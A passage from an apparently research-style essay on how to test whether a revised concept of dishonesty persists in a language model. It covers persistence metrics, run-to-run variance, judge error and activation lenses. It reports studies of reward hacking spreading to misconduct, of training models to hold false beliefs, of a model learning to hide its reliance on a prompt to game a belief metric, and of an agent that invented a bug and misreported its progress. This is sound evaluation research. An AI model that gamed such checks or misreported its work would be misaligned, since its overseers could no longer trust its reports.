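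These results also suggest another reading of *Shallow Beliefs*. An inoculation prompt may work partly because the model ties its misconduct to the prompt, which researchers then leave out when they test the model. They can't leave out a belief stored in the weights, so the documents might fail even if the association they were meant to override was fairly weak. However, if the documents had changed what hacking implied about the model, there should have been little misconduct in the first place.

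### Do models spring back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that a little further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

To test this, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they deteriorated faster in the second stage and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had come close to their pretraining behaviour. The same pattern appeared when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of a small model that had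 more pretraining.

In another test, the researchers saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning and trained some copies on the answers of others. Later copies learned to match earlier ones more easily than earlier copies learned to match later ones. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the last copy learned from the first and 0.235 when the first learned from the last.

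Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing all its training data into a limited space. When a small new dataset arrives, the model fits the older datasets less well. If $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and revision datasets, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the losses of fit, then roughly

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 = |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Ji and colleagues compare pretraining and revision to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. With a trillion tokens of pretraining and 200 million tokens of revision, the revision would lose 5,000 times as much as the pretraining. They derive this by assuming that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and they haven't tested the theory across a model's whole training.

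The experiments show that a revision can be easy to undo, but they are weaker evidence that models tend to return to their old behaviour. The unsafe examples directly taught unsafe answers, so a model would have become less safe just by learning from them. A better test would train the model further on material unrelated to safety and check whether the old behaviour returns. Evidence from this kind of test is mixed. Concern for animals faded during ordinary instruction training in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, but the effect that Tice and colleagues found lasted through training on more than two million conversations.

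Elasticity fits the other cases poorly too. The ship-dispatch samples weakened both motives, whereas elasticity should pull in only one direction. And in *Shallow Beliefs*, later training made the model worse than the original would have been after the same training, rather than returning it to the original's behaviour.

### Old associations with the word itself

A successful revision of "dishonest" could create a new problem, because the word would keep its links to malice and wrongdoing. Car advertisements that use a true statement to hide a crash are ordinary sales copy under the old definition, but examples of an assistant being dishonest under the new one. Training a model with the new definition on these advertisements might therefore make it more dishonest in general, much as training on insecure code did to GPT-4o.

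Nobody has tested this. If it happens, widening a moral concept would make careless training data more dangerous.

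## How can one test whether a revision has taken hold?

A developer can use a few hundred cases, several contexts and an unrevised copy of the model to test whether the wider notion of dishonesty has taken hold. Suppose the developer fine-tuned the model on short conversations in which a user describes what someone said and the assistant judges whether it was dishonest.

### Cases and contexts

The diagnostic cases, here true statements meant to mislead, must not have appeared in training. If the training conversations were all about sales, some test cases should change the subject, not just a detail like the make of the car being sold. One could be a job reference that praises an employee's punctuality to hide a theft.

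The test also needs control cases on which the old and new definitions agree, such as plain lies, full disclosures and lines spoken by actors. These show whether the revision has changed the model's answers in cases it should not affect. Instance Change, the measure used in ConceptEdit, had no such controls.

The developer then puts the same cases to the model in five contexts:

| Context | What the model receives | New-definition verdict |
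|---|---|---|
| Plain question | What the speaker said, knew and intended, then "Was this dishonest?" | "Yes" |
| Old-sense conversation | The same, after several turns in which the user calls only false statements dishonest | "Yes" |
| Retrieved text | The same, with search results that use the word in its old sense | "Yes" |
| Agentic task | A set of sellers' listings, messages and inspection records, with instructions to take down dishonest listings | Takes the listing down |
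| Further training | The plain question, after fine-tuning on unrelated data such as recipes | "Yes" |

In the agentic task, the model polices other people's listings instead of writing its own, which makes it less likely that a failure of motivation will be mistaken for a failure of the concept. A separate test should measure whether the model writes honest advertisements.

### Measuring persistence

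Let $A$ be the share of diagnostic cases on which the revised model gives the new verdict, and $B$ the share for the unrevised model. The plain question is closest to the training data, so it serves as the baseline, context 0. Persistence in another context $c$ is

$$\frac{A_c - B_c}{A_0 - B_0}$$

Suppose the revised model gives the new verdict on 92% of cases when asked the plain question and on 51% when asked after the old-sense conversation, while the unrevised model gives it on 10% in both conditions. Persistence is then (0.51 − 0.10)/(0.92 − 0.10) = 0.50, so half of the revision's effect remains after the conversation.

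The unrevised model has to be tested in every context too, because a context can change its verdicts. If the instructions in the agentic task led the unrevised model to take down 30% of the misleading listings, the same 51% from the revised model would mean a persistence of only 0.26. For the further-training context, the developer has to fine-tune both models on the recipes.

The formula works badly when the revision had little to change. If the unrevised model already called misleading truths dishonest in 80% of cases, the denominator would be only 0.12, and small errors in any of the shares would greatly distort the result. The developer should run the unrevised model first and look for kinds of case where it uses the old definition, then measure persistence on new cases of those kinds. Reusing the cases that revealed the difference would exaggerate it, because some of them would have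 shown it by chance.

A weak revision can also have perfect persistence. If $A$ is 0.30 in every context and $B$ is 0.10, persistence is 1, although the model still uses the old definition most of the time. The developer therefore also needs to report $A_c$ and the scores on the controls.

### What 200 cases can show

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a share $s$ measured on $n$ independent cases:

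$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 51% share after the old-sense conversation runs from 44% to 58%. Persistence combines four such shares, and if their errors are independent, its interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. So 200 cases are enough to show that the revision partly survived, but not to distinguish a persistence of 0.50 from 0.45.

Comparing two contexts is harder. If the revised model scores around 50% in both, the scores must differ by about 10 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends using the same questions for both sides of a comparison and analysing the difference on each question, which reduces the error when the same questions tend to be hard for both.

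These calculations assume 200 independent cases. A developer might instead write 20 stories and have a language model reword each one ten times. If the model being tested gave the same verdict on all ten versions of each story, there would be only 20 independent cases, and the interval around 51% would run from 29% to 73%. Miller found a similar effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

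A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In an example Miller works through, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third and asking it four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

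### Why one training run is not enough

Testing more cases measures one trained model more precisely, but it doesn't show whether training again would produce a similar model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the LoRA adapter and the order of the data. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of data or training method they had been trying to interpret.

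If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference a developer wants to detect, the number of runs needed for each method is roughly

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

This gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated $\sigma$ at 4.4 points. If persistence tests varied as much, a developer comparing documents with sample conversations would need 5 runs of each to detect a difference of 10 points in $A_c$, and 17 to detect a difference of 5.

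Three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. Some results varied between runs, but all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, as they were trained to. A revision might likewise look stable on the plain question but vary widely in the other contexts, so the developer should repeat the whole test for each run.

Jose and Stastny counted each training run as one observation when they compared misconduct in models that had learned reward hacking with and without their documents. All four runs with the documents scored worse than all five without. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so if the documents made no difference, this result would occur by chance once in 126 times, or 0.8%. With only three runs of each kind, all the runs of one kind would score worse than all the runs of the other 10% of the time by chance, counting both directions. A developer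 needs at least four runs of each kind to reach the 5% level with this test.

### When a model does the marking

One-word answers and deleted listings are easy to count. Free-form answers usually go to a judge, another language model that decides which definition each answer fits. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show how the judge's mistakes distort a score. Let $q_1$ be the share of new-definition verdicts that the judge recognises, and $q_0$ the share of other answers that it correctly rejects. If the true share is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

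$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

A judge that makes errors at the same rates in every context leaves persistence unchanged, even though it gets every individual share wrong. Subtracting $B$ from $A$ removes the last term, and dividing one difference by another removes the factor in front of $\theta$, so these errors cancel. But if the judge does worse in one context, perhaps because the answers there are longer, persistence changes. In this table, the judge correctly rejects 70% of other answers in every context. It recognises 90% of new-definition verdicts, except in the last column, where it recognises only 70% of them in context $c$.

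| | True share | Same errors everywhere | Worse in context $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_0$ | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| $B_0$ | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| $A_c$ | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| $B_c$ | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Persistence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model's answers it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judges by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 when grading Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B. In one of the paper's comparisons, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to the wrong model being ranked higher with high confidence.

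The remedy is to have people mark a sample of answers from each model in each context, estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ separately, and solve the equation above for $\theta$. This takes a lot of marking. In an example from Lee and colleagues, narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points took about 200 human-marked answers, and this test needs a sample for each of ten combinations of model and context.

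It is simpler to test without a judge where possible, and otherwise to ask the judge a narrow question. A judge asked whether an advertisement mentions the crash has much less opportunity to apply the old definition of dishonesty than one asked whether the advertisement is dishonest.

### Answers that fit neither definition

Many answers to questions about honesty will be neither yes nor no. Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers, and they also left out refusals to answer questions about events after the training cutoff. The original model refused about half of those questions and the fine-tuned model about a fifth, so the two models' scores were based on different selections of questions.

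Suppose that after the old-sense conversation the revised model calls 80 of the 200 remarks dishonest, calls 40 not dishonest and describes 80 as "complicated". Dropping the last group gives a score of 67%, while counting all 200 gives 40%. If the same model gave a clear verdict on nearly every plain question, dropping the hedged answers would hide most of the change. Reporting all three counts avoids this and shows whether the model went back to the old definition or only hedged more often.

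### Asking the model what it believes

The easiest test is to ask the model how it defines "dishonest" or whether it accepts the new definition, but the answers are weak evidence because the training text usually contains them. Baines and colleagues' models could recite the shipping charter while choosing crews by price, and Jose and Stastny's model approved of reward hacking but still became worse after learning it. Jose and Stastny suggest a harder test, training the model on something else and checking whether it generalises as one would expect if it held the new belief.

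One study of facts, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt*, shows how hard it is to test more than what a model says. It tries to make one model believe any fact placed in a marked section of its prompt, using a method called prompt-conditioned SDF. In training, the fact comes before each synthetic document and the loss covers only the document, so the model learns to write as if whatever is in the marked section were true. The main model, a version of Qwen3-8B, was trained on about 500,000 documents covering 1,025 facts. The training data also included true facts, so that the marking wouldn't become a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations with no fact or an irrelevant one.

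An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. In one test, the original model went along with the supplied fact in 30% of its answers, but its belief rate was 8% because it usually cited the prompt as its source.

On simple questions about facts not in the training data, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of facts raised the rate by roughly the same amount. But the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. After training on 4,000 facts, the rate was only about 0.6 on false claims from two public datasets, compared with 0.76 on the researchers' own facts. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did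 so without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following the marked text.

The trained model's belief was weaker when it was challenged. The researchers asked the model about a fact, told it that reliable sources disagreed, and then told it to correct itself. On one set of 80 facts, the trained model kept to the false fact through both challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

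Standard ability tests showed no damage from this training or from ordinary SDF on a single fact. However, the models trained on a single fact became more likely to classify invented things as real. When asked whether things such as the invented mineral "orrenite" were real or fictional, they gave "real" an average probability of 34%, compared with 1% for the original model and 12% for the prompt-conditioned model. A developer who revises a concept with synthetic documents should also include controls for this kind of side effect.

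### Training against the test

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing its prompt. A judge read the whole response, including the reasoning, and rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming the source. This raised the share of conversations in which the model withstood both challenges from 47% to 55%, and on some tests the model then did as well as those trained on a single fact.

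They warn that this makes the belief rate harder to trust, because they trained the model to score well on it. The model may have learned not to mention the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. Their failed attempts show how easily this can happen. An early version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The share of answers that relied on the fact reached 95%, but on direct questions most of those answers still cited the prompt. In another attempt, with a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning and had a perfect belief rate.

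If the developer rewards the model for calling misleading truths dishonest after an old-sense conversation, the model's score on the dishonesty test in that context also stops being independent evidence. Keeping some contexts out of training would help, though the model could still learn a habit that carries over to them.

### Reading the model's activations

Because they no longer fully trusted the model's answers, the researchers also looked at its activations through the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced this technique to find words that a model is disposed to say but may not be saying. They calculate how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and average this over many prompts:

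$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Multiplying a new activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step, which turns activations into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the list included "orange".

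The lens can reveal a conflict that doesn't show in the answer. Gurnee and colleagues began Claude's answer with an option Claude had earlier rejected. In 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for that option, though the word "BUT" stood out in the readout. A linear probe, by comparison, needs labelled examples of its target and may detect information that the model holds but doesn't use.

To look for hidden disbelief, the prompt-conditioning researchers counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten in the middle layers. These are the average counts just after the model had read the marked fact:

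| Model | False fact | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Prompt-conditioned | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The trained model showed no more sign of disbelief at a false fact than at a true one. A new lens fitted to the trained model gave the same result, so the old lens hadn't stopped working. But training also made the model less likely to register false statements elsewhere in the system prompt. The count for those statements fell from 1.74 to about 0.3, so some of the apparent belief may be a general loss of scepticism. The readout predicted moderately well which facts the model would defend when challenged after the reinforcement learning, but it failed to predict this for the prompt-conditioned model.

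Researchers can also remove a word's direction from the activations and see whether behaviour changes, which is stronger evidence than reading a list. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections based on Anthropic's constitution whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The training lowered the model's dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25. So the trained model's greater honesty depended on those concepts. On a second test, in which the model had a hidden instruction to deceive users, removing the directions for such words reversed only part of the improvement.

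A developer could similarly test the revised concept by checking whether "misleading" becomes more prominent as the model reads the seller's remark, and whether removing it changes the verdict. Finding nothing would prove little, because the lens detects only concepts with single-token names, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised behaviour may bypass what it detects. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports replicating the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B but predicts many false positives, and recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses. If "technically" kept appearing in the lens's output while the revised model answered "dishonest", that would be a reason to write more diagnostic cases, but it wouldn't prove that the old definition had survived.
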